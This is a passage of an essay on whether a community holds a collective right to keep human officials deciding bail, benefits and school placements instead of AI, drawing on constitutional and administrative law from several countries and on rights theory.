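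Juries also often fail to represent the community. People who can't afford to miss work ask to be excused, and lawyers remove others. In a 2012 study of felony trials in two Florida counties, Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson found that juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

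This finding seriously weakens the claim that a verdict is the judgment of the community. If part of the community is missing, its members can complain that others have judged in their name. The study also suggests a remedy, because a small change in who was available to serve made a large difference. Replacing jurors with software could reduce bias, but it wouldn't make the decision more representative.

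Evidence about mistakes is harder to interpret. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided some 3,500 cases that juries tried. The judges agreed with the jury in roughly 78% of them, and in most of the others the jury was more lenient. Some of those lenient verdicts were probably errors, while in others jurors may have had a different view of reasonable doubt or fair punishment. Better software could correct the errors, but the county's residents would still have to decide how much doubt justifies an acquittal.

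## Public powers reserved to human officials

Juries decide very few cases, and judges, ministers and other officials make nearly all other public decisions. Many legal systems reserve some of those decisions to people who hold public office. Several of these rules grew out of disputes about private companies, long before software was capable of the work. They might still forbid what the invented county's four offices did. It is less clear whether they give the public a right to human judgment or only set how a government must organise itself.

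### From German voters to German officials

Germany's Basic Law has an unusually full set of these rules. Under Article 33(4), the state must as a rule entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to public servants who owe it service and loyalty. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to judges. Under Article 104, only a judge may decide whether to keep someone in custody, so a German county couldn't let software make its bail decisions.

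The reason is Article 20(2), which provides that all state authority comes from the people. German constitutional lawyers describe a chain of legitimation from the voters to each official. One part is a series of appointments. Voters elect a parliament, which elects a chancellor, who chooses ministers, whose ministries appoint officials. The other part is the statutes and instructions that limit what an official may decide. The Federal Constitutional Court allows strength in one part to make up for weakness in the other, but together they must give the people effective influence over the official's decisions.

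In 1995 the court applied this reasoning to a law in Schleswig-Holstein that gave public employees' representatives a say over most measures in their offices. It found parts of the law unconstitutional because people who didn't answer to parliament could have made the final decision on how the state carried out its duties. This ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to give a profession its own right to keep judgment over public decisions. The county's caseworkers, for example, are a group, but they decide benefit claims on the public's behalf.

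A 2012 case concerned a man whom a criminal court had committed to a psychiatric clinic in Hesse. Employees of the company that ran the clinic locked him in his room after an aggressive outburst, and he argued that only public servants could do this. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected his complaint. Article 33(4) of the Basic Law allows exceptions, though not just to save money. The court accepted this one because public bodies owned the company, the state could give it binding instructions, and commercial pressure didn't affect how it treated patients.

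Software fits the part of the chain that concerns following instructions much better than the part that concerns appointment. A benefits system that applies a ministry's rules exactly may follow instructions more faithfully than most caseworkers do, but nobody appoints it to an office. If a vendor's model learned its weightings from old files, no minister chose those weightings either. The objection based on the chain is therefore stronger against a learned system than against a program that calculates rent benefit from a published table.

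Since 2017, Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has similarly allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between lawful results, for instance when it may order a shopkeeper to take down a sign but doesn't have to. It has a margin of assessment when it applies a broad standard, such as a candidate's suitability for the civil service, and the courts largely accept its view.

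Under this rule, the county could automate rent benefit but probably not school placements, where someone has to weigh a place at a sibling's school against a long bus ride. The rule covers only full automation, so it would not apply to a decision that a caseworker signs. German tax and social law also have their own provisions, which permit automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A German benefits office might therefore never have to apply section 35a.

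### A French limit on systems that revise their own rules

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that let public authorities base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators objected that a self-learning system could rewrite the rules it applied. They argued that the administration would then have given up its power to make rules, and that nobody could know the rules in advance.

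The Council upheld the law because it allowed algorithms to make decisions only under rules and criteria that the responsible authority had set beforehand, so in the Council's view the administration gave up none of its powers. The law also required the authority to tell people that an algorithm had made the decision, keep sensitive personal data out of it, and let them appeal to somebody who would not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council added that the authority must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, clearly and in detail, how it had worked in their case. It concluded that the authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

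Whether section 35a allows automation depends on how much room the rules leave for judgment, while the French limit depends on who sets the rules. This resembles Rousseau's division between general laws and particular cases. In France, the county's school office could use software if officials had fixed the sibling weighting themselves, but not if the system adjusted it every year based on parents' responses.

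The limit on self-revision would exclude fewer modern systems than it seems to, because a vendor can comply by training a model once, freezing it and asking the authority to approve each new version. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle, because an authority may approve a model without being able to say how a particular family's circumstances affected the model's output.

### The private prison in Israel

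In 2004 the Israeli parliament authorised a private prison, and a company built one near Beersheba. A law school's human rights centre challenged the statute, and in November 2009 the Supreme Court struck it down by eight votes to one. President Dorit Beinisch wrote that imprisonment by a company working mainly for profit infringes a prisoner's liberty more seriously than the same imprisonment by the state, and that it also infringes his dignity by making him a means for the company to earn money. The judges did not rely on a prediction that a private prison would treat inmates worse.

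The ruling is useful to a defender of the county's right because it doesn't depend on the prison having bad results. Edmond Levy, the dissenting judge, thought the court should have let the prison operate before judging its effect on rights. The majority answered that the wrong lay in who ran the prison. Someone who objects to a very accurate bail system has to make the same kind of argument.

But the wrong the court identified was to prisoners. The petitioners had also argued that Israel's Basic Law on the government forbids the state to privatise its core powers, which would have been a rule about the government's structure. The majority found it unnecessary to decide that point, so the court left open the argument that comes closest to a right of the public.

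### American limits on private decision-makers

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the American objection to giving public power to private parties in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A federal statute had let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, fix hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because those making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the competitors who had to obey them.

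The limit was narrow. Four years later the Court accepted a revised coal scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a government commission made the decision. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld an arrangement under which a private company estimates how much money is needed for the federal telephone and internet subsidy. The Federal Communications Commission has the final decision, but the company's estimates take effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. An AI system could probably fill the same role as the company.

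Congress has also limited what federal agencies may buy from contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments when deciding for the government. It excludes collecting information and advising officials.

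Bail and school placements would easily fit this definition, but the Act gives ordinary residents no way to enforce it, even when an agency's decisions affect them. The Act requires agencies to list the work that is not inherently governmental, and only contractors, their trade associations, affected federal employees and their unions can challenge the list.

### Australian decisions and the minds behind them

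Australian courts have considered whether an official can make a decision without thinking about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a letter to a taxpayer with a large debt, offering to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid. An officer had produced the letter by entering details into a computer template, and the tax office later said that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest.

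Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that here there was only the expression. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law would have to adapt as machines took over work that had once involved a human mind, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

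The majority's definition favored the government over the citizen in this case, though it might appeal to defenders of human judgment. If an automated letter contains no decision, a court may have nothing to review, and the authority may not be bound by what the letter said. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer program's decision as the department head's. People can then challenge the result, but the department head, who legally made the decision, may never have heard of them.

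An older line of cases is more helpful. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider representations about land that a group of First Nations women held sacred, but relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to "apply his own mind" to what the women had said, and that assistants could help him with the material but couldn't evaluate it for him. Justice Kiefel added that he had to understand who was making the arguments.

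Pasquale would extend this duty to decisions for which AI writes the reasons. He accepts that a camera recording a car passing a red light needs no elaborate explanation, and that no minister can read every page when one case has more than 700 submissions. He also argues that a language model only simulates appreciation because it predicts words. This argument is weaker because it depends on what AI can do, and current systems can set out and balance a party's reasons very well. The legal point doesn't depend on it, since Parliament had given the duty to the minister, who couldn't have passed it to a colleague either, however capable.

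### Judges and AI in Italy, India and South Africa

The most explicit rules about AI concern courts. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing orders and judgments. Italian lawyers call this a "reservation of humanity." The law took effect in October 2025, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

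Galgani's *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”* (2026) explains that the original bill was stricter and would have allowed AI only for organising and simplifying courts' work and for legal research. The final text lets AI assist more widely as long as the magistrate remains responsible for the decision. Galgani prefers the final version, partly because a narrow permission would have encouraged judges to use AI secretly. She also doubts that anyone can separate assisting from deciding. Using software to transcribe a hearing seems harmless, but using it to pick out the main arguments already involves a judgment about what matters.

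The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would go further. The court published them as a draft on 3 June for comment until 15 July, and they were still a draft on 24 November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Regulation 4 keeps AI subordinate to human judgment and gives judicial officers exclusive authority over law, fact and justice. Under regulation 8, an officer who decides with AI's help is solely accountable and can't excuse a bad decision by saying the system was opaque.

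Regulation 20 bans any judicial outcome that rests on AI alone. It also bans using AI to score a person's risk for any purpose, including flight risk and eligibility for bail. The invented county therefore couldn't use software to forecast whether defendants will return, even if officers still made every bail decision. The ban protects defendants from officers who defer to a number, but if the forecasts are as good as the county's, it also leads to needless jailings that they could have prevented.

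The same draft encourages courts to adopt AI for nearly everything else. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and requires written reasons for refusing a tool. An officer may skip checking an AI system's output if she records why.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute about school fees in the High Court of South Africa, a father appealed against an order that kept his two children at their private school. Both sides accepted that the acting judge's judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including a reference to a case that didn't exist. All three appeal judges kept the children at the school, and two of them declined to discuss AI.

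In a separate opinion, Justice Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, though she thought it the most plausible explanation for the invented case. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She wrote that if the true decision-maker had been a machine, she would have found that right infringed. She found no reported case in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had expressly left the reasoning or the result to generative AI. Her remarks state a principle, but they decided nothing in the appeal and do not bind other judges.

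### Four reasons for keeping an official

These rules rest on accountability, dignity, legitimacy and discretion, which protect different people. Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and suffer consequences for it. India's regulation 8 is the clearest example. This benefits everyone, including the person who loses a case, because officials who have to answer for their decisions tend to make them more carefully. But accountability doesn't require the official to have done the work. A judge could be fully accountable for 1,000 judgments she never read, as a solicitor can be for claims she never saw.

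Dignity concerns the person subject to the decision. The Israeli ruling relies on it, and so does Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia. In a March 2026 paper summarised by the Administrative Review Tribunal, he argued that resolving disputes has a human dimension that recognises people's essential dignity. UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* adds the rule-of-law argument that a judge, unlike software, lives under the law she applies and could in principle be put on trial herself. This is a good reason to want a human judge, but a defendant who finds software less humiliating to face than a bored magistrate may reasonably disagree.

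Legitimacy concerns where the authority to decide comes from, and Germany's chain shows this most clearly. *Carter Coal* also contains a version of this concern, since the Court contrasted self-interested producers with presumably disinterested officials. Unlike dignity, legitimacy matters even when a decision pleases everyone affected. If software grants a builder permission for a tower and no neighbour objects, nobody's dignity suffers, but residents could still ask who authorised the software to change their town.

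Discretion is harder to classify, because people value it for different purposes. In *Tickner*, the minister's attention protected the women whose land was at stake. Under section 35a, the absence of discretion mainly makes automation safe, because a correct answer exists and a court can check it. The public has a stake of its own only on a third view, that when a legislature leaves a choice open, it leaves it to people whom the public can question and replace.

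### Whether the public holds any of these rights

A rule on street lighting, for example, can benefit the public without giving it a right. One sign that a group holds a right is that someone can complain on its behalf. Another is the level at which the rule can be changed, since a right that the government can repeal at will gives its holder little security.

| Rule | Who can complain | Who can change it |
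|---|---|---|
| Germany, Articles 33(4) and 92 | A person whose own rights a decision affects | Two thirds of both houses |
| Germany, section 35a | The person the decision concerns | Parliament, by ordinary statute |
| France, limit on self-revision | The person the decision concerns | Constitutional amendment, or a new ruling |
| Israel, prison ruling | Prisoners and public-interest groups | Parliament, by amending a Basic Law |
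| United States, 1998 Act | Contractors, federal employees and their unions | Congress, by ordinary statute |
| Italy, Article 15 | A party who appeals | Parliament, by ordinary statute |
| India, draft regulations | A harmed party to a case | The court, or parliament by statute |
| South Africa, section 34 | Someone with a legal dispute | Two thirds of the National Assembly and six of nine provinces |

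Individuals enforce nearly all of these rules, usually because a decision affected them. The exception is Israel, where a law school's centre could sue over prisoners' rights without being affected itself, so the party allowed to sue is not always the one who holds the right. Germany's Lisbon judgment is the reverse case, because individual voters sued to defend their parliament's powers.

Some judges have mentioned the public directly. Justice Opperman wrote that the constitution guarantees verifiable law to the parties and "to the public at large." Of all the rules, this comes closest to naming the public as a holder of the right, but it guarantees law that people can find and check. An AI judge that cited only real cases, and cited them accurately, could satisfy it. A speech published by the High Court of Australia (2025) quotes that court's earlier statement that judicial power is part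 of the government of society, with aims wider than the concerns of the parties. Appleby, in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes judges as key constitutional actors. A judge who serves wider aims may owe something to people outside the courtroom, but it doesn't follow that they can demand a human judge.

The difference between courts and private arbitration gives better evidence. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, notes that arbitration rests on consent, so informed parties can agree to give AI a larger role. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes since November 2025, with a trained person reviewing each draft award. If the right to a human judge belonged only to the litigants, the parents in *FJL v TGO* should have been able to agree to let software decide, as they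 could in arbitration. But Justice Opperman also relied on the judge's oath of office, and litigants can't release a judge from that.

A limit on the judge therefore remains even after both parties have waived whatever rights they hold. It could rest on a right of the public, as the American rule that a defendant needs the prosecutor's consent to waive a jury might suggest, or only on a rule about the judge's role. Hohfeld's terms don't settle which. If a judge lacks the power to hand a case to software, somebody has a matching immunity, but an immunity isn't always a right, as Hart's example of the city council and the pension showed.

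Under the interest theory, the answer depends on whose interest justifies the rule. If the reason for the rule is dignity, the interest is that of the prisoner or the litigant, and the public's interest adds little. If the reason is legitimacy, no individual's interest explains the rule, since a person can receive an excellent decision from an official whom nobody authorised. The chain of legitimation begins with the people's authority and exists for the people as a whole. None of the German texts declares a collective right to human decisions, and a lawyer could describe them entirely as structural rules. But their justification has the form that Raz required of a collective right.

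### A machine that the state controls

A sceptic can object that several of these rules addressed dangers that a public AI system would not pose. The Israeli court objected to a company profiting from imprisonment, and the court in *Carter Coal* objected to producers who could burden their rivals. A system that the county built itself would have no shareholders or competitors. It would also obey instructions, as the German court wanted the clinic in Hesse to do. On these grounds, a public AI system looks safer than a private contractor, and in some ways safer than an official, who may be lazy or hold a grudge.

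The 1998 Act illustrates the gap in the law. It sorts work between contractors and federal employees, and an agency that replaces its own staff with its own software hasn't moved anything to a contractor. Read literally, the Act's definition still calls for employees, but the procedure Congress attached to it would never alert anyone to the change.

Part of the objection is factually wrong, because few governments train their own models. The county bought its systems, and the vendor's engineers chose the training data and many of the goals. The vendor may also care more about renewing the contract than about keeping the county able to leave. Concerns about private interests therefore apply to the people who build and sell the system, though a government could address them by owning the system and inspecting how it works.

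The rest of the reply depends on what public officials contribute besides obeying orders. The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued in 2013 that an act belongs to the state only if the person who performs it takes part in a shared practice, in which politicians can intervene and officials help work out what the public interest requires. A private guard follows a contract and doesn't take part in that practice. Software that the state can redirect at any moment is more open to intervention than the guard, but it doesn't hold office or share responsibility for the practice. It's debatable whether those differences matter if the software's advice is good.

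Officials can also refuse orders. German civil servants must tell their superiors if they doubt that an order is lawful, and they may not carry out one that violates human dignity. If a minister ordered the benefits office to reject every claim from one district, a hundred caseworkers would have to go along with it, and some would object or tell a journalist. If the office instead used a system that follows instructions perfectly, one person could carry out the order by changing the instructions. Designers could build software to refuse unlawful orders, and well-trained models do refuse some requests, but the government that gives the orders may also choose the software and its next version.

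So the first objection rebuts the reasons about profit and rivalry, but not those about appointment, answering for results and refusing orders. It also doesn't affect Section 35a, Article 15 or the Indian draft, because they exclude machines regardless of who owns them.

### Rules that a legislature can change

The other objection is that most of the rules that mention AI or automation are ordinary law, which legislatures can change. Germany's parliament could repeal section 35a next year, and German tax and social provisions already bypass it. Italy's Article 15 changed substantially between the bill and the final text. Under regulation 20 of India's draft, the bans are absolute and no authority may relax them, but regulation 57 requires periodic review of the regulations, and regulation 54 makes them yield to any inconsistent law.

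The county's claimant has a statutory right to review within ten days, even though the legislature could amend or abolish it. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a claim but no immunity against the legislature changing it. The lack of immunity is a serious gap for a group right to keep human judgment, because the legislature is one of the bodies the residents need protection from.

A legislature that repeals such a rule might argue that it represents the people, so they are waiving their own right. The German and South African constitutions suggest why this isn't always convincing. They let an ordinary majority run the government but require much broader agreement to change who exercises its basic powers. If two thirds of both houses voted to let software replace some officials, after an election in which the parties had debated it, the claim that the people had consented would be much stronger than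 if a finance committee had made the same change through a clause in a budget.

The constitutional rules are harder to change but vaguer. Article 33(4) applies only "as a rule," which leaves room for exceptions, and section 34 guarantees a court but does not explicitly require it to consist of people. Justice Opperman interpreted section 34 as requiring a human judge, but later judges could decide that software under a judge's general supervision also counts as a court. This change would not require a vote in the legislature, and residents might learn of it only from a judgment in someone else's case.

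## What the right would require and who could enforce it

Residents would depend less on how judges read an old constitution if their right had its own terms. For the invented county, those terms could state the claim, the power and the immunity as follows.

| Form | What it would provide | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No office moves most of its decisions to AI unless residents have agreed in a vote | The board, the four offices, the state government and the vendors |
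| Power | Residents can vote to return decisions to human officers | The board and offices, which must then staff the work, and the vendors, which must hand over the records |
| Immunity | No contract or law can permanently give up the residents' authority | The board and the state legislature |

Each body has a different duty under the claim. The benefits office violates it by letting the system issue decisions directly, and the board by paying for the contract without holding a vote. The state government would violate it by ordering every county to use the same bail system. A vendor has narrower duties because it doesn't run the county. It must not change how its system weighs cases without the county's approval, or keep the records in a format that only it can read.

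Someone other than the board has to be able to start a recall of bail decisions, because the board is the body that handed them over. Suppose that 7,000 signatures, or 5% of the 140,000 eligible voters, force a vote. If a majority votes to bring the decisions back, the bail court then has a duty to have human officers make them. The court can do that only if it still has officers, so the board's duty to keep enough of them practised at deciding bail has to start on the first day of the contract.

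The immunity takes away a power instead of imposing a duty. It would have to be in the state constitution, since a state can usually override a county's rules.

### Signatures and decisions

In the first year, caseworkers signed every benefit decision, so the office could claim that it had moved nothing to AI. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) explains why a signature may not be enough, by distinguishing whether a human actually influences a decision from whether one appears to. All four combinations could occur in the county.

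| | A human influences the decision | No human influences the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to decide | "Manifest humanity": an officer hears a bail case | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a caseworker signs drafts she has no time to question |
| No human appears to decide | "Faux automation": a vendor's hidden staff decide cases that its software seems to decide | "Full automation": the system issues decisions under its own name |

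A person can become a skeuomorph, a feature that survives from an older design after losing its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle-licensing office who has to refuse a digital insurance card. The customer sees a human face and expects that a good argument might help, but the clerk can't make exceptions.

Their own test is whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases, including the ability to override the machine. They also cite European data-protection guidance, which requires the person overseeing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it. The county's caseworkers had both in the first year, since they could rewrite any draft. It is harder to know whether the caseworkers were still using their judgment, because they changed few drafts, which could also mean that the drafts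 were good.

The county could plant errors to test whether caseworkers read the files. An auditor could slip 100 flawed drafts into a year's 12,000 benefit claims and stop any that get through before they reach a claimant. The county could conclude that caseworkers are reading the files if they catch 80, and mostly signing without reading if they catch ten. This works less well for school placements, because people often don't agree on what would count as an error. For those, the auditor could ask officers to defend a placement without seeing the system's reasons.

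The influence test is both too lenient and too strict for a group right. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count moving a case up the queue as influence, but a county whose officers did only that would have stopped judging cases. The test also excludes people who develop a system, because Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are interested in the system's effect on particular people. Residents who debate and set the bail standard every year would therefore not count as humans in the loop, even though they help make an important judgment.

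The right has to require judgment by people who answer to the residents, not just by any human, because a system that seems automated may rely on hidden human workers. In 2017, Expensify, an app that seemed to read receipts automatically, turned out to be paying people to transcribe some of them. If the bail vendor secretly relied on contractors in another state, those contractors would be deciding who goes to jail instead of the county.

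The appearance of human judgment can also keep residents from using their right. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that this appearance can lull people into accepting automation without asking whether they want it. Residents who think caseworkers decide their neighbours' cases have no reason to collect 7,000 signatures. The claim should therefore include public notice of how many decisions officers changed, how long they spent on each, and how they did in the auditor's test.

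### Where wholesale transfer begins

Because a wholesale transfer is defined as moving most decisions in a domain to AI, the law could require humans to make at least half the decisions in each domain. It would have to count domains separately, because if the county automated all 12,000 benefit claims and nothing else, humans would still make 70% of its 40,000 decisions.

A minimum share of decisions made by people is easy to check, but the planning office could meet it by having officers approve garden sheds while software decides where to build 600 houses. Weighting decisions by importance would prevent this, but then somebody has to decide how much more a housing estate counts than a shed.

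A list of reserved decisions, like Ontario's list of controlled acts, directly names the decisions important enough to reserve for people. But software may still do all the work before an officer signs, and the list covers only what its drafters thought of. If it mentions only placements, the school office could later use software to decide which pupils to exclude for bad behaviour and still comply.

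The law could instead test whether the county can still take decision-making back from its software. Each office might have to work without its software for two weeks a year and finish most of its usual cases on time. In the bail court, running this test on live cases would needlessly jail one or two people, so officers there should work on copies of files. This test comes closest to distinguishing delegation from a transfer that the county can no longer reverse. It also detects a gradual loss of skill.

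But a county could pass the exercise every year and let software decide everything for the other 50 weeks. It would keep the public good of having a team in reserve but lose most of the participatory good of judging together. Offices could also borrow staff for the exercise. Ten counties might all name the same 30 retired officers as their reserve, and those officers could not cover all ten if the software failed everywhere at once.

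A working recall is the best general test because it protects residents' ability to change their minds about any of the four offices. For bail standards and school places, where the case for shared judgment is strongest, the county would also need a short list of reserved decisions. The share of decisions made by humans is more useful as a warning than as a test. If it fell below half in any domain, the board would have to hold a vote.

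### Lubicon Lake and the Mau Forest

Even a precise right needs somebody who can bring a case. In 1984 Chief Bernard Ominayak complained to the UN Human Rights Committee on behalf of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in northern Alberta. The province had granted leases for oil and gas exploration on land where the Band's members hunted and trapped, and Ominayak argued that Canada had violated the Band's right of self-determination. Canada replied that the Band, one of 582 in the country, was not a people. It added that only individuals could use the complaints procedure, and only for individual rights.

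In *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), the UN Human Rights Committee did not decide whether the Band was a people, because the complaint procedure covered only individual rights. But it did not object to a group of similarly affected individuals complaining together. It found that many of the claims fell under Article 27, which protects the right of people in minorities to enjoy their culture with other members of their group, and that Canada had violated that article.

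Article 27 wouldn't help the county's residents, because it covers only ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities. Complaining together as individuals wouldn't help much either, because the county gave a proper review to everyone who asked.

The Band's earlier attempts in Canadian courts show why a claim needs an immunity to protect it. According to the complaint, the Band tried in 1975 to register a notice of its claim to the land. While the case was pending, Alberta changed the law to bar such notices and made the change apply from before the Band's request. The Band later asked a court to halt development until a trial. The court took almost two years to refuse, and development continued in the meantime.

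The Ogiek of Kenya could use a procedure better suited to a group. In October 2009 the government gave them 30 days to leave the Mau Forest, where about 15,000 of them lived. Two advocacy organisations complained on their behalf to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which asked Kenya to suspend the eviction. Kenya did not respond, so the Commission itself brought *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* before the African Court in 2012. Two members of the community testified.

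The African Charter, which the Court applies, gives rights to peoples as well as to individuals. The American Society of International Law reports that in May 2017 the Court found Kenya had violated several of the Charter's articles, including Articles 21 and 22, which concern peoples' rights to their natural resources and to development. No Ogiek person had to claim these rights as an individual.

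The Ogiek case took eight years, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations. The invented county took only six years to stop making its own bail judgments, so its last bail officer might retire before a court ruled. The court should therefore be able to order the county to keep its remaining officers and records until the case ends. It should be more hesitant to order the bail software switched off, because the county would needlessly jail about 20 people in six months without it.

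### Who could speak for the county

The simplest rule would let any resident sue, as any German voter could in the Lisbon case. The remedy can keep that resident from controlling a decision that belongs to everyone. If the court hearing the case finds that the bail court moved its decisions to AI without the residents' agreement, it can order a vote within six months, in which the resident who sued has one vote, like her neighbours.

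Few residents have the time or money for a lawsuit, and most don't know how the software works. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public when decisions about AI require expertise. It also treats whether to use AI at all in a given setting as the first collective decision, which the county skipped. Such groups can act quickly, as the organisations that helped the Ogiek did, but they have their own aims and funders. An organisation that depends on a caseworkers' union, for example, might never accept that software should handle rent benefit.

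The county could instead appoint a guardian with power to inspect the four offices and take them to court. A parent can enforce a child's right to schooling without holding the right herself, and an interest theorist could say the same of the guardian. A choice theorist would object that a guardian who can drop a case at will controls the duty, so the right seems to belong to the guardian. Adult residents, unlike a six-year-old, can also tell the guardian what they want. The guardian should therefore have to act if, say, 500 residents ask, and should have no power to waive the right for them. The board shouldn't choose the guardian or set the guardian's budget, because it is the most likely defendant.

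### The proposed Right to AI

Some recent proposals give communities considerable power over AI without requiring humans to make the decisions. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "Right to AI" that would let the individuals and communities AI affects shape and govern it. They contrast this with a right to an explanation or to contest a decision, which mostly helps one person at a time. They describe four levels of public influence, ranging from consumers who may fill in a survey to citizens who have considerable authority, for instance through assemblies that oversee how AI is used, while experts handle technical details.

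*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) develops the idea for streets and other public spaces. The right includes authority to "contest, revise, and decommission" AI systems. Cities could not buy systems they can't inspect, and contracts would state when the city may pause a system and when it must retire one. A standing panel of 12 to 18 people, most of them chosen to reflect the city's population, would meet every three months. It could block a project at the start if, for example, nobody had set limits on the system's use. Once a system is running, the panel could only recommend stopping it. In the invented county, the decision would then rest with the board that let the changes happen.

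*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a study in which Montréal residents compared images of public spaces from an image generator with images from a version that researchers had adjusted to local preferences. Residents preferred the adjusted version in 33% of 2,100 comparisons and were neutral in 52%. Mushkani treats neutral answers as a reason for discussion or for limiting what the system may be used to justify. These answers might show that residents' values conflict or that the pictures omit what matters, but some residents may not have cared which image they saw. Either way, a city couldn't honestly claim that software tuned on these answers carries out what its residents want.

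The Right to AI and a right to keep human judgment both include the power to end a system's use, but they protect different things. Residents with a full Right to AI could choose the bail software's aims, audit it every year and still have it make every bail decision. This would satisfy the Right to AI, and it would also satisfy the right to keep human judgment if the residents had agreed to hand over the decisions and could take them back. But switching off the software wouldn't bring back the officers it replaced. If the county had nobody to take over, it would probably buy another system.

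The Right to AI also protects more people because it covers anyone a system affects, including visitors and workers. The man from across the county line could therefore help govern the bail software that decides his case. A right to keep human judgment has the advantage of applying before there is any system to govern. It would require the board to vote before the first wholesale transfer and to keep its officers in practice afterwards.

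### Rights without users and officials who use them

If the state recognised the residents' right but gave nobody a way to invoke it, they could still have a moral right. A choice theorist would say that they had no right at all, since nobody could control the duty. But the Ogiek had failed in Kenya's courts before the African Court ruled in their favour, and it would be strange to say that they acquired their rights only with that ruling. The UN Committee likewise accepted that all peoples have a right of self-determination while declining to decide whether the Lubicon Lake Band was a people.

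However, the objection is sound as a criticism of a legal right. If only the government can enforce the right, as with California's SB 947, residents depend on officials who may have approved the transfer. If a county adopted the right without a petition, a guardian or a right to sue, the right would be little more than a policy.

It is also a problem if only officials use the right. Suppose a state auditor finds that the county's bail officers jail defendants from one neighbourhood more often than similar defendants from elsewhere, and the state orders the county to use software. The board replies that the community has a right to human judgment. That reply may be sincere, but it uses the residents' right to protect the board's own officers from scrutiny. Because the board owes duties under this right, it should have to win a residents' vote before invoking the right against the state. Even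 then, the right wouldn't entitle the county to keep treating those defendants unfairly.

The officers are usually residents, so they may sign a petition or campaign for a recall. A hundred officers fall far short of the 7,000 signatures needed, so they have to persuade people who have no job at stake. They have more influence in the vote itself. If 14,000 people take part and the officers bring 1,000 friends and relatives, they could decide a close result. A minimum turnout requirement would reduce their influence, but it would also let a board that opposed the recall defeat it by persuading people to stay at home.
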